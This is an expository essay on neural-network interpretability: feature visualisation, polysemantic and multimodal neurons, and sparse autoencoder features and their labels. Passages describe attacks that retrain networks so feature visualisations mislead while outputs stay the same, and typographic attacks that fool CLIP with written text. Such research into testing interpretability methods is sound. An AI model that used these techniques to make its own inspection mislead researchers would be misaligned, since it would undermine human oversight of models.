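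No one expects ordinary training to produce this circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualised its output units, fed the pictures back into the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity scores so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations from the "cat" visualisation were no more like those from a cat photograph than the activations from a pizza photograph were.

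They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. This seems a little too strong. The test covered only output units and one way of making the pictures. Detectors in early layers may be easier to visualise. The pictures of curve detectors, for instance, agreed with six other kinds of evidence. But given this result, we can't safely infer from a convincing "cat" picture that the network recognises cats by what the picture shows.

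Their last argument is mathematical. Suppose a feature's activation depends on one number x between 0 and 1, and we know that its lowest value is 0, at x = 0, and its highest is 1, at x = 1. Two functions that fit are

f(x) = x¹⁰⁰  and  g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰⁰.

At x = 0.5, f is almost 0 and g is almost 1. A perfect visualisation would give the same image for both, though f ignores nearly everything and g responds to nearly everything. Our best guess at x = 0.5 is 0.5, which is wrong by about half the range in both cases. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general and several narrower classes of function, no way of interpreting the highest and lowest points can guarantee a better prediction.

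The theorem concerns guarantees, and the features that training produces may behave better than the worst case. People in Borowski's experiments, for example, predicted activations well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always looking at photographs alongside the synthetic images.

Photographs can mislead too, if someone has tampered with the network. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) describes how to retrain a network by minimising

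α · L_A + (1 − α) · L_M,

where L_A is low when the photographs that most activate a feature change as the attacker wants, L_M is low when the network's outputs stay the same, and α sets the balance between them. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) reports an attack that changes the photographs and the synthetic images together, with no practical loss of accuracy. In a version of AlexNet altered this way, most of the features it examined ended up with the same pictures.

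*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) raises the concern that retraining a network to change these pictures could also change how it works inside, even if its outputs stay the same. If a feature that used to help recognise horses now helps recognise boats, a new picture of a boat isn't deceptive. The paper's method therefore adds a term to the loss that also preserves the network's internal activations. Only an attack that does this clearly shows that a feature's picture can change while its role stays the same.

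### The gull chick and the painted stick

Even without tampering, the strongest cause of a state may not be what the state represents. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. Around 1950, the biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus.

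It would be strange to say that the chick's visual state represents painted rods. Millikan and Neander would disagree about what it does represent, as they do about the frog's pellet. Millikan would say the state means something like a parent with food, so the chick's strongest response is an error. Neander would probably say it means a visible pattern, such as something long and thin with a contrasting red part, so the chick makes no mistake. An ordinary bill has this pattern too, so even on Neander's view the state doesn't represent the rod in particular.

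If a state represented whatever excites it most, chicks would be wrong at every meal in the wild and right only in Tinbergen's experiment. If someone later made a rod that the chicks responded to even more strongly, we would have to say that their response to the first rod had also been a mistake. Likewise, the neuron that responds to manes would represent a pattern of static that never occurred in training, and its response to every horse would be an error. That pattern would also depend on the range of pixel brightness the image format allows.

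The object that produces the highest reading on a bathroom scale might be a piano, but the reading represents weight, not pianos. Some features may work the same way, with activation representing the amount of some property. The image that excites such a feature most would then just be an extreme case of that property.

Even a perfect detector can respond most to something that is nothing like the thing it detects. The view that the most exciting image shows what a feature represents still has something in its favour. If a feature's activation measures how much evidence there is for a horse, the image that excites it most should contain the best possible evidence for a horse, and we might expect that to be a very clear picture of one.

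Suppose a chick has only one measurement to go on, the redness of an object. Parents' bills have an average redness of 6 and other objects an average of 4. Both vary around their averages in the usual bell-shaped way, with a standard deviation of 1, and the two kinds of object are equally common. The logarithm of the odds that an object with redness x is a parent's bill is then

[ (x − 4)² − (x − 6)² ] / 2 = 2x − 10.

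The odds are about 7 to 1 for a typical bill, with x = 6, and about 1.2 million to 1 for a rod with x = 12, even though hardly any bill is that red. A chick that calculated the odds perfectly would still prefer the rod. Its state would represent a parent's bill in both cases, and it would be wrong about the rod because it learned in a world without rods.

Nguyen and colleagues explain their fooling images in much the same way. A classifier learns to separate classes, not what each class looks like, so an image can be far from every real example and still lie deep inside the region for one class. Many of their images repeated a detail, such as a patch of pattern, and when they removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. A picture with more ears than a real fox has could excite a fox feature in the way the rod excites the chick.

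So feature visualisation can be informative even though its pictures don't show a feature's content. The rod helped biologists learn which properties of a bill the chicks respond to, because they could change its colour, shape and contrast one at a time. An exaggerated picture of fox ears suggests that the feature distinguishes foxes from other things by their ears. On Neander's theory this is close to finding the content, though we would still need to find out how pronounced the ears must be. On Millikan's theory it only shows how the network detects foxes, and we would have to examine how later layers use the feature.

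A visualisation is even less useful for checking Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept. An image of scattered ears isn't an instance of the concept "fox", and a picture can't show how removing the feature affects the network's predictions.

The image also may not be specific to one unit. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that an image made to excite the output unit for "hartebeest", a kind of antelope, may excite the unit for "impala" even more, because the two animals look alike. To find what is special about a unit, they suggest maximising its share of the whole layer's activity instead. The resulting image may show what distinguishes a hartebeest from an impala rather than a whole hartebeest.

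### When a strange image is useful

Researchers can also use synthesised images to look for unexpected associations. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools* (2022), Casper and colleagues attacked classifiers by changing the internal activity of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. The attacks therefore tended to look like textures or parts of objects rather than like static. The researchers looked for recognisable things in the images, guessed which of them had caused the wrong label, and tested the guess by pasting an ordinary photograph of that thing into other photographs.

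This last step can confirm an association that a synthetic image alone can't. Suppose the patches that turn "cow" into "horse" often look like white fences. If pasting a photograph of a fence beside a cow also changes the label to "horse", then the network associates fences with horses in photographs as well as in optimised images. The test doesn't show whether a feature that fires on the fence represents horses or fences.

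Whether we call the altered image an attack or an explanation seems to depend partly on whether we understand the alteration. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for a decision to go the other way. In an example that Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, take from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to a person who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have agreed if the income had been £45,000. To find such an explanation for a classifier f and an input x, we look for the input x′ that solves

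minimise d(x, x′)  subject to  f(x′) = y′,

where d measures the size of the change and y′ is the other decision. An attacker who wants the smallest change that turns "panda" into "gibbon" solves the same problem.

Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same, but they think the two differ in two ways. Adversarial changes usually alter many input numbers slightly, while a good explanation alters only a few. Adversarial images also don't come from the space of real images, so they don't describe a way the world could have been. Browne and Swift reply that some attacks change only a single pixel and still explain nothing. Other attacks still work after someone prints the altered image and photographs the print, which is an ordinary object in the world.

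They argue that the difference is whether people understand what was changed. We know what an income is, so we understand how a higher one could affect a loan, but a slightly greener pixel has no such meaning for us. On this account, the same change can explain a result to one person and not to another. For example, it may be true that a network would have labeled a dog photograph "cat" if the photograph had contained a certain faint pattern. That would explain a good deal to someone who knew what the pattern was and why it goes with cats.

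The obvious way to make such changes understandable is to describe them in terms of the network's own features, for example "it would have said 'cat' if the whisker feature had been active". Browne and Swift think explanations of deep networks will need something like this. But we can't use a feature in an explanation until we know what it represents, and synthesised images were supposed to help us find out. Browne and Swift suggest that whether a unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with whiskers. That standard brings back the disjunction problem for any unit that also fires on a certain kind of static.

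## Does a neuron that responds to several different things have one meaning?

Many neurons respond to several different things in ordinary inputs, which haven't been optimised to activate them. Some respond to clearly related things, such as an actress's face and her written name. Others, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to things with nothing obvious in common, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A polysemantic neuron could have many meanings, as the word suggests. It could also have one meaning and sometimes fire by mistake, or one meaning broad enough to cover everything it responds to.

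### Faces, names, cats and cars

Doctors sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures start. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings made with these electrodes from neurons in eight patients while they looked at pictures. One neuron in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to the letters of her name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of anyone else as Catwoman. A written name looks nothing like a face, so the neuron can't have been responding to a shape they share.

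Responses to names were uncommon. The team recorded from 993 "units", each a single neuron or a few that the electrode couldn't separate. Of the 132 that responded to at least one picture, eight responded to a person or object and also to its name. In a later study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 86 of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching name. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron that responded to a picture of a banana, its smell and the word "banana".

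In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found similar neurons in CLIP, a model trained to match images from the internet with their captions. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a comic, and to an image of the word "spider". The team sampled 50 neurons from a late layer. They could interpret 76%, classed 18% as polysemantic, and couldn't make sense of the other 6%.

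The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1. According to Olah and colleagues, it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When researchers optimised images to excite it, they got a whole cat's head with whiskers as well as the chrome and corners of a car. Such images are weak evidence of what a feature represents, but they count against the possibility that the neuron responds to a single pattern shared by cats and cars, such as a resemblance between eyes and headlights. Goh and colleagues concluded that the neuron was "genuinely OR(cat, car)". That describes well when the neuron fires, but it doesn't settle what the neuron means.

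### Three hypotheses

People can use an ordinary word for two kinds of things for different reasons. "Sibling" has one meaning, which covers both brothers and sisters. "Bank" has two separate meanings, a riverside and a financial institution, rather than one meaning that covers both. "Horse" has one narrow meaning, and someone who calls a cow a horse in the dark is applying the word incorrectly.

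A record of when the neuron fires can't show which of the three hypotheses is right, even if a label can combine several concepts. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes a method by Mu and Andreas that uses such labels. The label "cat or car" could fit the firings perfectly under all three hypotheses. The hypotheses differ in what they predict about the later layers.

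| Hypothesis | Content when the neuron fires on a car | What the later layers should do |
|---|---|---|
| One concept with errors | "Cat", which is false | Treat the car as evidence of a cat, which tends to make the output worse |
| One disjunctive concept | "Cat or car", which is true | Treat cats and cars alike for at least some purpose where this helps |
| Several contents sharing one vehicle | "Car", which is true | Use other neurons to work out which content applies |

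InceptionV1 contains a good candidate for a disjunctive concept. Some of its neurons detect left-facing dog heads and others detect right-facing ones, and the two groups inhibit each other. A later neuron responds to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". The direction a dog faces is usually irrelevant to classifying it as one of around a hundred breeds, so it makes sense for later layers to treat both cases alike.

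One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, so the network mixes cars with dogs even though it had already separated them. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they think a later layer can still recover the information about dogs as long as dogs and cars don't appear together.

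A small invented network shows how a later layer could do this. Let M be a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, F one that responds to fur, and W one that responds to wheels, each with an activation of 0 or 1. Two later neurons calculate

cat = max(0, M + F − W − 1)  and  car = max(0, M + W − F − 1).

A photograph of a cat gives M = F = 1 and W = 0, so "cat" is 1 and "car" is 0. A photograph of a car gives M = W = 1 and F = 0, so "car" is 1 and "cat" is 0. In a photograph of a dog, only F is active, and both later neurons are silent. If an experimenter then turns M up to 1, "cat" rises to 1. In a photograph of a truck seen from the side, only W is active, and turning M up raises "car". The same change to M has different effects because the later neurons combine it with different evidence. If M meant "cat" and sometimes fired by mistake, turning it up should favour "cat" in both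 photographs.

This test doesn't completely rule out a disjunctive concept, because other information can narrow such a concept down. For example, "sibling" has only one meaning, even though combining it with "male" gives "brother". We also need to know whether any later neuron uses M for something that cats and cars have in common. Such a use is easy to see for the dog-head neuron but hard to think of for "cat or car", since ImageNet has no class that contains both.

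This neuron's response to cars also seems unlikely to be an error. InceptionV1 trained on many photographs of cars, so if the response had usually made the output worse, training would have tended to weaken it. The cow at night was different because the training set contained no such image. The most plausible hypothesis is therefore that this one neuron carries separate contents for cats and cars. The evidence is incomplete because Olah and colleagues don't report how accurately later layers recover the mixed information.

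If this hypothesis is right, a single neuron is too small a part of the network to have content by itself. In the example, M and F together represent a cat, and M and W together represent a car. This makes networks harder to interpret because, as Olah and colleagues point out, when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

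### Triggers that belong together

One of the recordings from epilepsy patients seems to show an error. A unit responded to photographs of the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to photographs of the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House. That answer is evidence, independent of the firing, that the patient mistook the temple for the opera house, and the unit fired in keeping with that mistake. Without the answer, the recording would have suggested that the unit represented "Sydney Opera House or Baha'i Temple".

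Most of the other double responses don't look like mistakes. The team also found a neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston alone, but not to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* adds that this neuron responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a neuron that responded to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, whom few people would mistake for each other, but not to Sylvester Stallone. All three appeared in the *Rocky* films, so "characters from *Rocky*" would be too broad a label.

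Arruda and Quian Quiroga explain such responses by association. They propose that a group of neurons represents each person, and that the groups for associated people overlap. If you meet two people at the same event, a neuron that used to fire only for one may start firing for the other too. The rest of the group would then determine which person the brain is representing, much as the fur neuron does for cats. But the overlap is also useful, because it links the two people in memory. So a neuron may have several meanings even when the things it responds to are associated.

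A rival explanation is that a neuron might represent a certain look, which two actors could share. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports that neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to faces or objects that fall within one region of a space of visual features. Arruda and Quian Quiroga criticise an earlier study of this kind for showing each picture only once and setting a low threshold for what counted as a response. They add that the responses came too late to be part of visual perception. Appearance alone also can't explain why a neuron responds to a person's written name.

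Goh and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a neuron in CLIP is closer to a topic. They found a neuron for Donald Trump in every CLIP model they examined. In one model, they labeled about 650 images that activated this neuron to different degrees. Among images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. It also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

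If the neuron means "Donald Trump is in this picture", its response to Pence is an error. If it means "Trump or Pence or a certain red hat", its content is an unwieldy disjunction. "This picture has something to do with Trump" is a simpler reading with a single broad content, and it explains why the response is weaker for Pence. But almost anything has something to do with Trump, so the neuron would rarely be wrong.

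Some of CLIP's neurons respond to things that are only loosely related. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined" and suggest that the combination may be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet distinguish the words. If so, the neuron's response to "Philip" may have begun as a confusion with "Philadelphia" and become a second meaning once later layers learned to separate the two. Goh and colleagues add that the combinations could also be coincidences.

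### An apple labeled "iPod"

CLIP's response to written words makes it easy to fool. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP recognised an apple as an iPod when the apple had a handwritten note reading "iPod" on it. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. To measure how often such attacks work, they printed a piece of text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 photographs, which changed 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the most likely label to the target.

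| Text added to the photograph | Target label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* links the last of these attacks to a "finance" neuron in CLIP, which responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by forcing this neuron to fire. Nobody seems to have traced the apple's label to one neuron, but suppose a single feature responds both to photographs of iPods and to the word "iPod". What does it represent when it fires on the apple?

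The neuron can't simply mean that the word "iPod" is present, because it also fires on photographs of iPods with no writing. A feature in an earlier layer might detect the word, and its firing on the note would be correct. Even CLIP's late layers have some neurons that respond to spelling, such as one for words that end in "-ing".

"An iPod, shown or named" fits the apple better, and on that reading the feature makes no mistake. But "meow" isn't the name of a cat, and dollar signs don't name a piggy bank. To cover these attacks too, we would have to widen the contents of the cat and finance features to include anything people associate with cats or money. Each feature would then represent a topic again, rather than a thing or its name.

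CLIP's training gives some support to the topic reading. Online pictures containing the word "iPod" are often advertisements or photographs of the packaging, and their captions are likely to mention iPods. The feature would have helped in training by raising the scores of such captions. On Millikan's theory, its content might be something like "iPods are part of what this picture is about". A good caption for the apple would probably mention the note, so the feature's firing may well be correct.

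The final classification is still wrong. People who use CLIP as a classifier give it descriptions such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", and take the best match as naming the object in front of the camera. People who experimented with CLIP in 2021 reported that better-worded descriptions made these errors much rarer. That suggests the network had information about both the apple and the note, and that the original descriptions made poor use of it.

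The attack is also evidence against the feature having two separate contents, "iPod" and "the word 'iPod'". If it had both, we'd expect later layers to distinguish them using the neurons for spelling or other evidence of writing. In successful attacks, the final layers instead respond to the word much as they would to the object. So the feature more likely has one content, which could be narrow, so that firing on the word is an error, or broad enough to include the word, so that firing on it is correct.

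People have a milder version of the same problem. In the Stroop effect, people are slower and make more errors when naming the colour of a word for a different colour, such as "red" in green letters. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP this task and found a very high error rate.

These results are for CLIP models from 2021, and vision-language models from 2025 and 2026 may not make the same mistake. A model that answers in sentences can describe the picture as an apple with a note on it. Its iPod feature could still fire, but that would then look much less like an error.

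### How test inputs create or hide a disjunction

In all these cases, we assume that researchers have found the neuron's real triggers. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a neuron's apparent triggers depend on the dataset researchers search. They took neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, and collected the sentences that activated it most in several datasets. The sentences from questions on the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels included one about taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

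A researcher with only one of these datasets would have given the neuron a simple label and had no reason to doubt it, while someone with all three might conclude that it means "song, dated event or someone taking something out". Across four datasets, the neurons the team examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

But the neuron may not represent any of these things. The team also examined random directions in BERT's activation space, which they had no reason to think the network used. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the sentences furthest along a direction or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets from random directions, 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

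This happens largely because BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to resemble one another even if the direction has nothing to do with the resemblance. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in one dataset are usually unlike those in another. Some of the patterns may have come from the annotators, who differed a lot in how many they found.

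Despite the illusion, some of BERT's neurons show patterns that hold across datasets. For 1.9% of pairings of a neuron with a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four datasets. By chance, this would happen in a single dataset only 1.7% of the time, and almost never in all four. So some directions do track something throughout the space, but the inputs that activate them most strongly are a poor way to find out what it is.

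A neuron can also seem to respond to several things when it responds to one property that looks different in different kinds of text. All nine sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues print for neuron 221 contain a proper name, such as Eric Clapton, Everton or Lara. If the neuron responded to names, its strongest examples could be questions about songs on Quora and sentences about battles on Wikipedia. The shared names may well be a coincidence, since names are common in all three kinds of text, but a researcher could check by adding and removing names without changing the rest of each sentence.

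The choice of inputs can also hide a disjunction, such as "cat or car". Suppose a neuron's activations are normally distributed, with an average of 10 for photographs of cats and 8 for photographs of cars, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Among 1,000 photographs of each, the ten strongest cat photographs will mostly be above 12.3, a level that fewer than one car in 100,000 would reach, so a researcher who looks at the ten strongest photographs overall will see only cats.

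The recordings from epilepsy patients may have concealed disjunctions in another way. Quian Quiroga and colleagues first showed each patient about 94 pictures, then showed several new pictures of whatever had produced a response. This is a good way to find out whether a neuron responds to every kind of picture of Halle Berry, but a poor way to find out whether it also responds to something unrelated.

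The number of responses suggests that many of these neurons have other triggers. If a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and each neuron responds to only one of them, a session with about 90 pictures should produce a response in fewer than 1% of neurons, but about 14% of units responded. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the team chose pictures that had already produced responses and some units contained several neurons. But Quian Quiroga and colleagues also thought each cell might represent more than one class of images, because responses were easy to find.

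More varied inputs make the illusion less likely but don't rule it out. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of them. It still warns that the illusion could occur if a neuron reaches its highest activation only in one kind of text.

Goh and colleagues recommend looking at examples from the whole range of a neuron's activation. They did this for a neuron in CLIP that responds to East Africa. The examples that activated it most strongly were mostly flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations are much more common, and those were mostly responses to people's ethnicity, which a researcher who looked only at the strongest examples would have missed.

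## What do language-model features represent when they fire outside their label?

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a polysemantic neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To get features that are easier to label, they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions. Researchers have since labeled many such features, including the coffee feature that fires on "coffin".

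Language-model features also fire outside their labels. These features are numbers that a sparse autoencoder calculates from the language model's activity, and researchers train the autoencoder after the language model is finished. An unexpected firing could therefore come from an error in the autoencoder rather than in the language model.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds a feature

At each token (a word or part of one), a layer of the language model produces a list of activations, x. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the formulas for the autoencoders they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the company Anthropic released in 2024. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates an activation for each feature i:

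fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ).

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, eᵢ · x is the model's activity along eᵢ, and bᵢ is a bias. The other half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activation and adds up the results to produce a copy of x:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

Training adjusts all these weights to make the average of the following as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term grows when the copy is inaccurate, and the second grows when features are active. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. Because every active feature adds to the loss, the autoencoder learns to leave most of them at zero.

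The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token, and the autoencoder's reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations. About 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

The loss has no term for concepts or for the model's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that a feature could reflect a pattern in the text that is irrelevant to what the model does, so they test each feature's effects separately. The weights eᵢ, which determine when a feature fires, can also differ from the direction dᵢ that the feature adds to the copy.

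### Precision and recall

Once the autoencoder has found a feature, a language model usually writes the label. *Precision* is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept in the label is present, and *recall* is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. The invented horse feature that fired on 95 of 100 horses and on 18 night cows has a precision of 84% and a recall of 95%. (Some papers swap the two terms, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the feature will fire.)

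Unexpected firings lower precision, but a label can have perfect precision and still be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Since "hates" is a third-person singular verb, every such firing fits the label. The mistake only showed up when sentences generated to match the label didn't activate the feature. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their labels, described another feature as responding to web development instructions. Text written to fit that description didn't activate it either, because the feature responds to code in the programming language Dart.

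The usual tests can easily miss a label that is too broad. In these tests, a language model uses the label to tell passages where the feature fires from other passages, often chosen at random. Few random passages are about web development, so the wrong label would pick out the Dart passages almost perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test, which also includes as many as 50 passages where the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction fires. One language model writes each label from examples across the feature's whole range of activation, and a different one tests it. Using the whole range gives some protection against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found when they looked only at the strongest examples.

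*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that common ways of scoring labels still reward broad descriptions even when they are inaccurate, and that the scores barely distinguish one kind of autoencoder from another. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats its own labels as "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names. That seems wise, and if a feature fires outside a label like these, the label is the first thing to check.

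### Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge

Precision is easiest to measure when a computer can recognise the concept, so Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which has its own set of characters. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5.

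Recall was lower. For example, the feature did not fire on several occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a different feature fired instead. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and an automatic score for Arabic script was 0.74.

Bricken and colleagues also found a feature for DNA sequences, which are long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The feature fired on sequences that contained spaces or punctuation, but their automatic test for DNA missed these sequences. Someone who trusted the test would have counted those firings as errors.

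Because no simple test can tell whether a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fit the text for about 1,000 firings of their Golden Gate Bridge feature. The scale ran from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (a clean description). The strongest firings matched the label very well. The feature also fired on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and on images of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. The feature is therefore unlikely to respond only to the English name.

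But the ratings fell as the activation weakened. The feature fired weakly on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, objects that most of the feature's firings are unrelated to the bridge, so naming the feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security.

Templeton and colleagues are less worried, because the largest activations affect the model most. They also found that setting very small activations to zero can make features match their labels better without making the copies much worse. A comment on the LessWrong post suggests ignoring everything below about half of a feature's maximum. This would make the labels more accurate, but it could hide activity that matters, because forty weak activations can together have more effect than three strong ones, as in the interference example.

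Researchers sometimes respond to unexpected firings by changing the label. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in code written in Python, C and Scheme. It didn't fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so "typos in code" looked like a good label. Then they found that it also fired on division by zero and on functions given the wrong kind of input. They relabeled the feature as one for errors in code instead of calling these firings mistakes. Typos and division by zero have something in common that a programmer would care about, which is hard to say of the cases in a disjunction like "coffee or coffin". The feature's effects also fit the broader label. When the team turned the feature up on correct code, the model continued with an error message.

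### Is a weak firing weak evidence?

*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives several possible reasons why weak firings match the label less well. The model might use a feature's strength to represent how confident it is, or the feature might respond weakly to related ideas. The autoencoder might not separate features cleanly, other features might interfere, or the label might be slightly wrong.

If strength represents confidence, a weak firing doesn't mean that the concept is present. It means that the text provides some evidence for the concept. We can measure that evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the feature fires at a given strength when the concept is present than when it is absent. Bayes' theorem then gives

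odds of the concept after the firing = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose 0.1% of tokens are about the Golden Gate Bridge, and a certain weak activation has a likelihood ratio of 50, occurring, for example, on 5% of tokens about the bridge and 0.1% of the rest. In a million tokens, the feature then fires at this strength on 50 of the 1,000 tokens about the bridge and 999 of the 999,000 others. The bridge is therefore present in 50 of 1,049 cases, or about 5%.

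The firing is wrong 95% of the time if it means "this text is about the Golden Gate Bridge", but right every time if it means "this text multiplies the odds that the topic is the bridge by 50". Similarly, if a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on five of them, the forecasts were good, including those for the 95 dry days.

The figures for Arabic script fit this reading surprisingly well. The last column below follows from them and the base rate of 0.13%.

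| Activation | Firings on Arabic script | Odds of Arabic script multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 25% | 260 |
| Any activation | 81% | 3,300 |
| Above 5 | 98% | 38,000 |

Even the faintest firings, which are mostly on other text, make Arabic script hundreds of times more likely than it was before.

A weak firing also affects the model's predictions as weak evidence of Arabic should, by raising the odds of Arabic tokens much less than a strong firing does. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the score of each possible next token is roughly proportional to its activation. Adding z to a token's score multiplies that token's odds by exp(z). If an Arabic token's score rises by 1 for each unit of activation, an activation of 0.5 multiplies its odds by about 1.6, and an activation of 5 multiplies them by about 148.

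The Golden Gate Bridge feature is less natural to interpret as a measure of confidence. When a passage names Alcatraz, it would be odd for the model to be 5% confident that the landmark being discussed is the bridge. But the model was trained mainly to predict text, and a passage about Alcatraz may well mention the bridge a few sentences later, so a weak firing could be reasonable evidence about what comes next.

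On the evidential reading, a firing can still be misleading if it favours the concept more than the text warrants. For example, the coffee feature responds to the fragment "coff". If the tokenizer splits both "coffee" and "coffin" after "coff", the fragment is some evidence of coffee, at least outside a story about a funeral. If "coffee" is a single token, a separate "coff" token shows that the word is probably something else, so the firing is misleading.

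The disjunction problem also comes back, because we still have to say what the firing is evidence *for*. In the million-token example, suppose that 5,000 of the non-bridge tokens are about other San Francisco landmarks, and that 600 of the 999 misplaced firings fall on these. The firing then has a likelihood ratio of about 270 for "San Francisco landmark", compared with 50 for "Golden Gate Bridge", so it is better evidence for the broader concept. Strong firings might favour the bridge more, but we'd need a reason to let them determine the content of the weak ones.

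### The model's mistake or the autoencoder's?

When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature fires on something that isn't in the text, the error may be in the model or in the autoencoder. For example, if a coffee feature fires on text that has nothing to do with coffee, the model may have misrepresented the text as involving coffee. Alternatively, the autoencoder may have measured coffee activity that the model doesn't have, in which case the model hasn't made a mistake about coffee.

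Some of the mismatch comes from the measurement, because how often a feature seems to misfire in the same language model depends partly on how many active features the researcher allows the autoencoder. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) looked for features that fire on words starting with a particular letter, using many autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Autoencoders that allowed only a few active features per token tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while those that allowed many tended to have first-letter features with low precision and high recall.

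### A letter feature that skips "short"

The clearest case of mismeasurement is a feature that failed to fire on a word that fits its label. In one of these autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seems to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.81. The feature fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", where another feature that responds to variants of "short" fired instead.

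The model could still name the word's first letter, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labeled examples of the model's activations) could identify it too. The "short" feature carried the missing information. Its direction overlapped with the probe's "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as the main S feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount.

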